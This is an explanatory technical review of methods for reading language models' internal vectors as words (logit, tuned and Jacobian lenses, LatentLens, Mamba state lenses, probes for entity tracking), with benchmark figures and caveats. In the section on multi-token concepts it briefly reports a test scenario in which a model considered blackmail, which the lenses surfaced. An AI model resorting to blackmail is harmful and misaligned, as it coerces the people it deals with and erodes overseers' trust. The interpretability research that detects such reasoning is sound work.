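A transformer language model keeps one vector for every token of the text, rather than a set of memory slots that can be compared with words. Each layer adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and plays the same role as EntNet's decoder matrix $R$. The products are the logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

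Only the vector after the last layer goes straight into $W_U$. To read a vector from layer 20 of a 60-layer model as words, a researcher has to put something in place of the 40 layers that would normally process it further. EntNet hardly had this problem, because only the matrix $H$ and the function $\phi$ lie between its memory and the decoder matrix. In a language model, no single matrix can reproduce what the later layers do, and the main readouts differ in what they use instead. They share the form

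$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}\big(M_\ell(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $M_\ell$ is the stand-in for the later layers.

| Readout | Stand-in | Where it comes from | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | $h_\ell$ | nothing added | meaningless words in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens (2023) | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | training on the model's own predictions | gives the answer, not the steps towards it |
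| Jacobian lens (2026) | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | average effect of small changes | noise in the first third of the network |

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, skips the later layers. Introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, it applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to $h_\ell$. This can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so an early layer's contribution remains part of the final sum. Near the end of the network, the remaining layers add little, and the logit lens comes close to the model's real output. At earlier layers, the method assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 20 as after layer 60, which training does not guarantee. Comparing an EntNet slot with the rows of $R$ without applying $H$ would rely on the same unsupported assumption.

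Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer was "red". To reach it, the model first had to work out "Mars". The lens gave both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues replaced the missing layers with a learned map. Their tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It matches that prediction better than the other two lenses at every depth, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the vector holds now. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" as its top word from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower.

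In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changes the vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input text. A readout can therefore get better at predicting the output without containing any more information about the vector.

### Replacing the later layers with their average effect

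The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from a different question: if this vector changed very slightly, how would the model's later output vectors change? For each entry of $h_\ell$ and each entry of a final vector, there is a number that gives the size of this effect. The table of all these numbers is a matrix called the Jacobian. The lens averages it over many texts and positions:

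$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

$t$ is the position of the vector that changes, and $t'$ runs over that position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though 10 were enough to outperform the two older lenses. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. The method needs no labels for what the vectors should contain, and reading a vector takes a couple of matrix multiplications.

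Averaging over many contexts shows which words a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, which can differ from the word it leads to in one text. Suppose that slightly strengthening the "France" direction raises the score of "France" by one unit in 95 of 100 contexts, and raises the score of "Paris" by one unit in the other five, which ask for a capital. The average effect is 0.95 on "France" and 0.05 on "Paris". If we use this average to read the vector in one of the five capital questions, the top word is "France", the intermediate step, even though the model is about to answer "Paris". The tuned lens can give "Paris" instead, because it is trained to use any information in the vector that helps predict the model's answer.

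The 2016 readout is almost a special case of the J-lens. If $\phi$ is the identity, EntNet compares the vector $q + Hu$ with its decoder matrix. If we also hold the attention weights fixed, the Jacobian of this vector with respect to slot $j$ is $p_j H$, and the average over many questions is $H$ times a positive number. That number doesn't change the order of the words, so the J-lens would rank them by their dot products with $Hh_j$. Henaff and colleagues ranked words by their cosines with the same vector. Arbitrarily stretching the coordinates can reorder the cosines, but it doesn't affect the J-lens ranking, because the J-lens keeps the row lengths that the model uses.

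A linear approximation around the average vector $\mu$ would be a constant plus $J_\ell(h_\ell - \mu)$, but the lens computes $J_\ell h_\ell$. Leaving out the constant avoids the tuned lens's problem with $b_\ell$, but the term $J_\ell\mu$ remains and pushes the same words up the list at every position. Subtracting each word's average score, as one would to correct for hubs, would remove this term.

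### What the J-lens recovers

In one of the clearest demonstrations, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. They read the vectors in the middle of the word "crookedly". The top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of the word being copied. Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt or the output.

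To test this more systematically, they collected six kinds of prompt in which the model has to compute a known concept that is neither in the text nor the next token. These include two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. The score depends on how high the concept ranks at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six, beating the logit lens by a modest margin on two and a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt.

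The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, and the six tests support that view. But it means researchers can't check the readout by comparing it with the model's output. They need prompts whose intermediate steps are known in advance, or they have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

These tests also leave much unmeasured. A concept counts if it ranks highly at any layer, so there are dozens of chances for a match, and irrelevant words that rank just as high don't lower the score. Gurnee and colleagues write that middle-layer readouts usually make sense but some don't, and they haven't counted how often. The words also describe only a small part of each vector. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors, typically from up to 25 J-lens directions at a time, these directions never accounted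 for more than 10% of the variance.

### Looking for neighbours among words in context

All these lenses compare a vector with a fixed table that has one entry per token. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the table with a large collection of vectors that the model produces when it processes ordinary sentences. They wanted to read the visual tokens of vision-language models, which are vectors computed from small patches of an image and fed into a language model alongside the text. A person can look at the patch and judge whether the words fit.

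The method works as follows:

1. Run the language model over about 3 million short image captions.
2. Store the vectors of the words in these captions at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per token.
3. Compare the vector of an image patch with all stored vectors by cosine similarity.
4. Return the nearest words together with the captions they came from.

For an image patch that shows part of a church tower, a near neighbour is the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. The surrounding text can clarify an ambiguous word. For a patch of a building, the neighbour "stories" comes from a sentence about a building with many stories, so it clearly means floors.

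A researcher could do the same with EntNet by comparing the milk's slot with slots from thousands of other stories in which the true state is known, instead of with the decoder matrix. If the nearest slots all came from stories in which an object was in the garden and someone was still carrying it, the readout would suggest that someone was still carrying the milk, which the word "garden" leaves out.

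Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the top five words fitted the image. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with human ones on 1,020 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Averaged over 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens met this standard with LatentLens. For the same tokens, the figure was 32% using the input embeddings and 24% using the logit lens. The standard is generous because it requires only one fitting word in five and accepts words for things elsewhere in the image. The gap between the methods is more informative than the 68% because GPT-5 judged all three by the same standard.

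The logit lens has trouble with images of written words. When a patch contained the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Output rows are trained to predict what comes next, which suits reading EntNet, where the answer comes next, but not reading an image patch.

The nearest neighbours of an image patch at the first layer mostly came from the language model's middle layers, often 8 to 16. The vectors that enter the model from an image therefore resemble words it has already processed in context more than they resemble raw word embeddings. This would explain why comparing them with the input embeddings worked much less well.

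The method's full collection takes about 26 GB per model, but in a test on three models, 1% of it performed nearly as well (67% of tokens passed, compared with 72%). The words the method can return depend on the captions. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the content they found affects the model's output.

LatentLens also ranks by cosine, and on two of the larger models only 33% to 35% of visual tokens passed. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops in three models to hubs, a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. Standardising each dimension separately for image and text vectors removed the hubs, and 50% to 80% of tokens then passed across all layers.

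This update matters for a comparison from two months earlier. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, built another stand-in from the model's own weights. They first looked for the attention heads that the model needs to transcribe words in images. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing instead, the model answered "feathers". They then added up the matrices that determine what each head copies from the vector it attends to:

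$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V .$$

Feucht and colleagues apply $L$ to a vector before the logit lens and call this the verbalization lens. According to the same judge, it was on par with LatentLens on three models and 40.5 percentage points better on Llava-Next-34B. But Krojer and colleagues later found hubs in three models, including Llava-Next-34B, and Feucht and colleagues describe no correction for them. At least part of the 40.5-point difference may therefore come from a flaw that standardising would fix. The verbalization lens still has the advantage of needing no stored collection.

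### Reading a recurrent memory

The closest relative of an EntNet slot in a current language model is the recurrent state of a Mamba model. A transformer can look back at the vectors of all earlier tokens. Mamba instead carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next and rewrites it each time:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t .$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $x_t$ is the input from the current token, and $y_t$ is what the block passes on. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the block keeps, $B_t$ what it adds, and $C_t$ what it reads out. All three can depend on the current input. In EntNet, the gate also depends on what the slot already holds, so the ball's slot could respond to a sentence about Mary. A single Mamba block has no gate that depends on its stored state, so a similar update would need information from earlier blocks.

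Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the J-lens to these states. They computed how a small change to each number in the state would affect the model's final vectors at the current and later positions, averaged the result over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and used the average as a map from the state to the vocabulary:

$$J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J^{s}_\ell\, s_{\ell,t}),$$

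where $Z$ is the sum of the final vectors. A second version leaves out the effects that pass through later states of the same block.

They ran the six kinds of prompt from Anthropic's study on four Mamba models and counted how many kinds the state scored higher on than the same model's residual stream. The state scored higher on all six for Mamba-2, on five for Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four for the other version of Mamba-3. These counts use the better of the two state lenses for each kind of prompt, which favours the state. Even without that advantage, if the state and the residual stream were equally good readouts, the state would score higher on four or more of the six about a third of the time, so the count of four is weak evidence on its own.

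The Mamba-2 result is much stronger because a single version of the state lens won all six comparisons, several by a wide margin. In the table, a concept that always ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores 0.5, and one outside the top hundred scores 0.

| Kind of prompt | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factual steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
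| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Rhymes | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Misspelt words | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The last column gives the kind of baseline that the 2016 readout lacked. Wang and Reid shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens, which keeps their values but destroys their connection with the lens. Most of the score disappears. The remaining score is highest in arithmetic, perhaps because the right answers there are common tokens that come up easily. For rhymes, the shuffled state gets about half the score of the real one, so the content of the memory can account for only the other half of an already low score.

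Combining the two readouts worked better than using either alone on five of the six kinds of prompt, so the state and the residual stream make different things readable. Wang and Reid illustrate this with a prompt about which country lies north of the US state where the Space Needle stands. From the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, "Seattle" was the top word for the state of block 28. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top hundred at every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The answer depends on Washington, the state, rather than Seattle, the city, so the example shows that an association stayed readable, but not necessarily that the model needed it as a step. In another prompt, about emeralds and birth months, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never reached the top hundred words for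 the state.

Word lists give a less selective picture. As a model read a list of 80 words, Wang and Reid counted how many of the earlier words appeared among the top five at any block. Towards the end of the list, the average was 7.5 for the state of Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Pythia's lower count doesn't mean it remembers less, since it can access the earlier words at any point. The count also depends heavily on how many blocks one reads. For Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 with a few blocks to 7.5 with all 63.

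The state lens doesn't show which entity a word belongs to, because a Mamba state has no named parts and the lens turns a block's whole state into a single list. Tied keys helped make EntNet's table easy to interpret. When "garden" came from the milk's slot, a reader knew that the milk was in the garden.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can only name concepts that have a token of their own. In a test scenario where the model considered blackmail, the lens's top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext", and a reader had to guess the full words. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so in those models an intermediate result of 22 has no row in $W_U$. EntNet did not have this problem because every answer in its stories was in the vocabulary.

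Gurnee and colleagues responded with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear. The average vector at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, gives the word's direction:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all other words, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the vectors vary in each direction, so the formula gives less weight to directions that vary a lot. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. With this lens, the top word in the blackmail scenario was "blackmail". But a researcher has to choose the words in advance, each word needs a few hundred runs of the model, and some words ranked near the top in many texts where they weren't relevant. Gurnee and colleagues removed these hubs from the list.

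A second model, trained to propose whole phrases, produced "delete keys while iterating" at a line of faulty code, which describes the bug better than any single word could. This method takes much more compute because it requires training two additional models.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tried to get complete concepts with less computation. Their Concept Lens takes high-ranking fragments such as "black" from an existing lens, gives the model the original prompt again and has it complete each fragment, for example to "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a neutral text, derives a vector from the model's processing of that text, and scores how well this vector matches the one being read.

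On 2,400 prompts and five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the fragments came from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when they came from another single-token readout, the R-lens. With the template lens, the figure was 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the list of candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, so most failures occurred because the model had not generated the right concept as a candidate.

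In the first stage, a model that rereads the prompt may propose "black hole" because of the text, whether or not the vector contains it. Given the prompt and the right first token, the model completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. The evidence about the vector therefore comes only from the second stage, which ignores how likely the model was to propose each candidate.

Even with longer words, a list doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear in it without any indication that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the model adds structure that a flat list can't display.

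### Why the early layers are noisy

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that the lens can't read.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical analysis from August that they describe as work in progress, support the second explanation. They start from a known theorem. If the vectors $h$ follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and $f$ is the function that turns them into later output vectors, then

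$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under this condition, the average Jacobian is therefore the best possible linear stand-in for the later layers. Two kinds of error arise in practice: the later layers aren't linear, and real vectors aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, the only model they tested, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the end of the network. (Their formula for the total error simply adds the two squared terms, which is correct only if the vectors vary equally and independently in all directions.)

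This makes failure of the lens a more likely explanation, but there may also be less to read. The image studies also point to lens failure, since the verbalization lens and LatentLens both found fitting words at the first layer, where the logit lens found few. Noise from one lens therefore doesn't prove that a vector is empty. However, image vectors have already passed through a separate image network before the first layer, while text token vectors have not.

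The J-lens and the tuned lens give different words, "Mars" and "red", although the theorem seems to imply that they should agree. It equates an average of derivatives with the slope of a prediction, but it treats the output as a function of a single vector. A transformer's output also depends on the vectors at other positions, which partly explains the difference. Suppose an answer depends only on the vector at an earlier token, and the vector we read tends to vary along with it. A linear prediction would give our vector a clear slope, but the derivative with respect to it would be zero, because changing it has no effect.

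The template lens shows that the difference matters in practice. Gurnee and colleagues motivate it with the same theorem, using it to estimate the right-hand side, while the J-lens estimates the left. If the theorem's conditions held, the two lenses should behave alike, but the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or its neighbours, while others involve a few special positions that influence, or depend on, many others. When they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of layers and positions with the right concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The count rose on five of six kinds of prompt and fell slightly on questions with two factual steps. With only the strongest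 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5. Repeating the right word in many places raises this count, and wrong words don't lower it, so it doesn't show whether the filtered lens is more accurate.

### Does the advantage carry over to other models?

In comparisons on Anthropic's own models, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt. Wang and Reid ran the same kind of test on other models, with mixed results. In Pythia, the J-lens again did better on all six. In the residual stream of Mamba-2, it scored higher on only three and was clearly behind on arithmetic, with 0.460 against 0.647. In Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba blocks with attention, it was ahead on one. These models differ in size, training and design, so the tests don't show why the results differ.

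In Mamba-2, one coordinate may be part of the problem. Its typical size is 128 times the median coordinate's, and it gives the J-lens directions of many words a large shared component. But when Wang and Reid removed the matching row from the lens, scores fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on three kinds of prompt and rose by more than 0.01 only for rhymes. The coordinate evidently carried some of the information the lens was meant to recover, so deleting it is not a safe way to improve the readout.

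## Do language models keep a state of the story that could be read?

A readout can find the milk's location in a vector only if the network has stored it there. Once EntNet has read a sentence, its slots are all it keeps of the story, so it can't answer a question about where the milk is unless they contain enough to work that out.

A transformer keeps much more, because each layer stores a pair of vectors for every token it has read. Attention heads at later tokens can search these vectors and copy from them. This store grows in proportion to the text, as *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out, while a persistent state like EntNet's stays the same size.

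In a language model that reads from left to right, the stored vectors also never change. EntNet rewrites the milk's slot when Mary walks into the garden, but the language model's vectors for "milk" in the first sentence date from before that move. To keep a current world state, the model would have to write it again at later tokens. It may not need to, because it can look up who took the milk and where she went when the question arrives. Until then, it may have no vector that links the milk to "garden".

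Correct answers don't show whether a model stores an object's location while reading a story or assembles it at the end. Drożdż and Heilbron asked people and models where an object ended up in short, natural-sounding stories (*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, 2026). People were right 75.3% of the time when they wrote the location and 79.3% when they chose between options. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, and even a model with 410 million parameters reached human level. The results held when the objects had invented names, so the models were getting the locations from the stories.

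### Early evidence from probes

The usual way to look for a stored state is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal vectors. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, did this with BART and T5, two transformers whose encoders read the text in both directions. Such an encoder can add information about later events to the vectors of the words that introduce an entity, so those vectors can work somewhat like a slot.

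One set of texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A linear probe on T5's representations of the words that introduced a beaker got that beaker's final contents exactly right 75.5% of the time. Assuming that nothing had changed gave 62.7%, and the best probe on a network with random weights gave 64.9%.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, then separated the easy cases from the hard ones. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its original contents, and in another 24.9% it had become empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8% on these two groups combined, but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of cases, where the answer requires combining the original contents with later instructions.

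Li and colleagues had also tested whether the vectors affect what the model writes. They took a text that drains one beaker and replaced the vectors of a second beaker with its vectors from a text that drains it. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts, so its output did depend on these vectors. But a drained beaker is one of the easy cases, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors held the result of several steps.

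### Where everything is, and what one box contains

Kim and Schuster designed a cleaner test with objects in seven numbered boxes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used a version of it to look for a stored state in left-to-right models, mainly CodeLlama-13B (2023). Each text lists the contents of the boxes, then gives up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one between boxes. It ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". If the peach starts in Box 1, and the operations add the watch and move the apple in from Box 0, the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

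Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the model's vector at the final "the". Each set had 100 probes, one for each possible object.

| Probes | What they predict | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance, according to Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which box the object is in, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Local | whether the object is in the box asked about | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

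The third set accurately predicted whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The vector therefore contains some information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not which box each one is in. The global probes also did poorly on Llama-3.1-70B. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a world state as they read.

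The 0.9 score makes the local probes look better than they are. With seven boxes, only about one mentioned object in seven is in the box asked about, so a probe that always answered "no" would score about 0.86. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there (precision). At the box number in the question, two words earlier, these figures were 36% and 9%. At the box numbers in the preceding operations, they were 29% and 13%. The contents of the box become much easier to read in the last two words. By then the model is about to name one of the objects, so the local probes may largely be reading its answer.

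The global probes' score doesn't require information about the other boxes either. Suppose the vector held only the number and contents of the box asked about. A probe could then place about a seventh of the objects correctly and guess the rest from eight options, for a score of about $1/7 + 6/7 \times 1/8 = 0.25$.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Tang and colleagues tested the operations only at the last layer, where vectors are closest to predicting the next token, and a middle layer might have held more information about the state. Second, CodeLlama-13B is bad at this task. In the setting used for the probes, it listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B scored 26% to 56% with empty boxes included, though it did much better with two worked examples in the prompt. Perhaps these models lack a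 readable world state because they do the task badly, and a model that did it well would have one.

### The same question in a model that succeeds

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) provides evidence against that possibility. In its stories, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R contains. Gemma 2 9B scored the right object highest among the candidates every time.

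Oh and Demberg copied vectors between versions of a story that differed in one box or object, to see which positions affected the answer. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt. It should have passed through the representation of Box R if the model had updated that box's contents after the swap. Information about the two boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap onwards. Copying the vector at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect than copying the one at the end of the swap sentence.

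The model therefore seems to leave the original pairs as they were and use the swap to redirect its search. When asked about Box R, it looks up what the text originally paired with Box S. With only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, the model was still right 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

The pairing depends on markers that identify items by their position in the text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes these markers for characters, objects and their states. For example, the first character mentioned gets a different marker from the second. When a question names a character and an object, the model uses copies of their markers to find the matching state. A nearest-word list would probably miss these markers, because a direction that stands for "second box mentioned" may not lie near any word.

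Transformers can learn to work out states step by step if training requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies models trained or fine-tuned to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, layer by layer. Tang and colleagues looked for similar steps in their box stories, using only stories that the model completed correctly. If the model applied the operations one after another, the box's earlier contents should be readable at earlier layers than its final contents, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues suspect the results differ because their stories name every object an operation affects, so the model can retrieve the names without tracking each change.

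### The "remove" tag

How the models handle removal also suggests that they don't keep a proper record of each box. Tang and colleagues found that a sentence removing the jar from Box 2 lowers the jar's rank among the possible answers even when the question is about a different box. This shortcut causes no errors in the original test because each kind of object occurs only once, so a jar that has left Box 2 and hasn't moved elsewhere isn't in any box.

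To find where the model records the removal, they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". The "removed" label was readable at both the object's word and the box number. They then erased the directions these probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's word, in fairly early layers, made the model name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number had no such effect, although the probes had been more accurate there. The "removed" label that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object, with no reliable link to the box it came from.

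If so, the model should go wrong whenever removing an object from one box doesn't mean it is gone from all of them. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes it from Box 0, where it never was, and asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
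| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The first case is the weakest evidence because the instruction makes no sense, and a person might also assume the hat is gone. The story about two pills has no such problem, and both models often got it wrong. The larger model almost always handled the peach correctly, so it must have some way of taking a later "put" into account.

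Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures in both models, but it restored the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the order of events, since the model also has to detect that "put" came after "remove".

### A decoder that keeps its own record

Liu seems to have found the opposite, recovering almost every object's location from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, with its weights frozen. The stories came from bAbI's tasks 2 and 3. At the end of each sentence, Liu took the model's vector from layer 14 and tried to decode the locations of all three objects from it.

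A linear probe that predicted these locations directly was right 42.0% of the time and never got a whole story right. Liu then trained decoders to predict where each person is and who holds each object, and used the bookkeeping rule for held and unheld objects to derive the objects' locations from these predictions.

In the milk story, for example, after "John went to the hallway" the decoder should predict that John is in the hallway and has the football, so the rule puts the football there too. Once he has put it down, the decoder should predict "nobody" as the holder, so the rule keeps the football in the hallway when he goes to the kitchen.

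The rule needs accurate predictions for people and holders, and single vectors didn't provide them. A small neural network that looked at one sentence's vector at a time got people's locations right only 50.9% of the time. Liu therefore linked the predictions with a conditional random field, a model that scores a whole sequence of states together. Leaving out a term for the first state, the score for a person's locations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

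$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big[A(y_{t-1},y_t) + B_t(y_{t-1},y_t)\big].$$

$u_t$ measures how well each location fits the vector of sentence $t$. $A$ scores moves between locations in the same way at every sentence, and can learn that people usually stay where they are. $B_t$ also scores these moves, but its scores depend on the sentence. It can favour a move to the hallway from anywhere when the sentence is "John went to the hallway", and John staying where he is when the sentence is about Sandra. The decoder chooses the sequence of locations with the highest total score.

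| What the decoder predicts | How it links sentences | Object locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| object locations | no link (linear probe) | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| object locations | $A$ and $B_t$ | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| people and holders | no link | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| people and holders | $A$ only | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| people and holders | $A$ and $B_t$ | 98.1% | 82.8% |

Linking the sentences helps little when the decoder predicts object locations directly, because a sequence of the football's locations doesn't record who is carrying it. A version that used only the story so far still reached 97.3%, so later sentences aren't essential either.

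### How the two results fit together

The high score doesn't show that any single vector contains the whole world state. Even if the vector at "John put down the football" contains nothing about the hallway, the decoder can still place John there, because it already has the hallway from the previous sentence and $B_t$ can favour John staying where he was. The decoder combines the events itself, so each vector needs to supply only the latest one.

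This explanation, which is an inference, reconciles Liu's 98.1% with the finding of Tang and colleagues that a full world state is hard to read from one vector. Neither study ran the other's test, and their models and stories differ. But when Liu's decoders had to rely on single vectors, they did poorly too. (The 42.0% isn't directly comparable with the score of below 0.3 for the global probes, because Liu also counts objects whose location is still unknown.)

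Liu's control supports the explanation. The same decoder reached 98.5% accuracy when it received only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences. It did at least as well without the language model's processing. Liu therefore warns that high accuracy doesn't prove that the model maintains the decoded state.

In this control, the decoder works much like EntNet with tied keys. It keeps a separate record of each person's location and each object's holder, and updates these records from sentence vectors that contain no context. The decoder's records hold the world state, as EntNet's slots do. But Liu trained the decoder on the correct locations and holders, while EntNet learned only from answers.

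None of this proves that Qwen2.5-7B has no stored world state. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, a failed linear probe shows only that the fact isn't linearly readable where researchers looked. The state could be spread over many tokens, with each person's location stored, for example, where the text last mentions them. Liu looked only at the ends of sentences, and in the main experiments only at one layer.

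### Why trained probes need controls

A trained probe can itself learn part of what researchers attribute to the model, and Liu's result is one example of this general problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure one version of it. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

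| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the memorising task.

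Giving each word one random label doesn't suit a story, where Mary's location changes from sentence to sentence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a better control for changing states, which gives each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. In a task about whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect, while the accuracy of probes trained on the swapped labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

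Swapping the labels wouldn't have exposed the problem with Liu's decoder, however, which is that it can work out the locations from the events in the text without memorising anything. The decoder would probably have failed on locations from another story, because the sentences would no longer match them. Its success on the real labels would then have looked like evidence about the language model. Only the control with input embeddings revealed the problem. *Excess Separability*, which compares two sets of texts, therefore requires both a control with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets.

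The nearest-word readout doesn't need either control, because nobody trains it on the correct locations and it reads one vector at a time. When "garden" is the nearest word to the milk's slot, the readout can't have computed that location from the story. It still needs a baseline for chance, such as comparing its words with the true locations from other stories.

### What probes gain in return

Probes can detect facts that no single word expresses. Liu's decoders can predict "nobody" as the holder of the football and "unknown" as Daniel's location, neither of which EntNet's word lists could show. Tang and colleagues' probes can predict that a given object is no longer in a given box. A word list might include both "jar" and "removed" without showing which box the jar was removed from.

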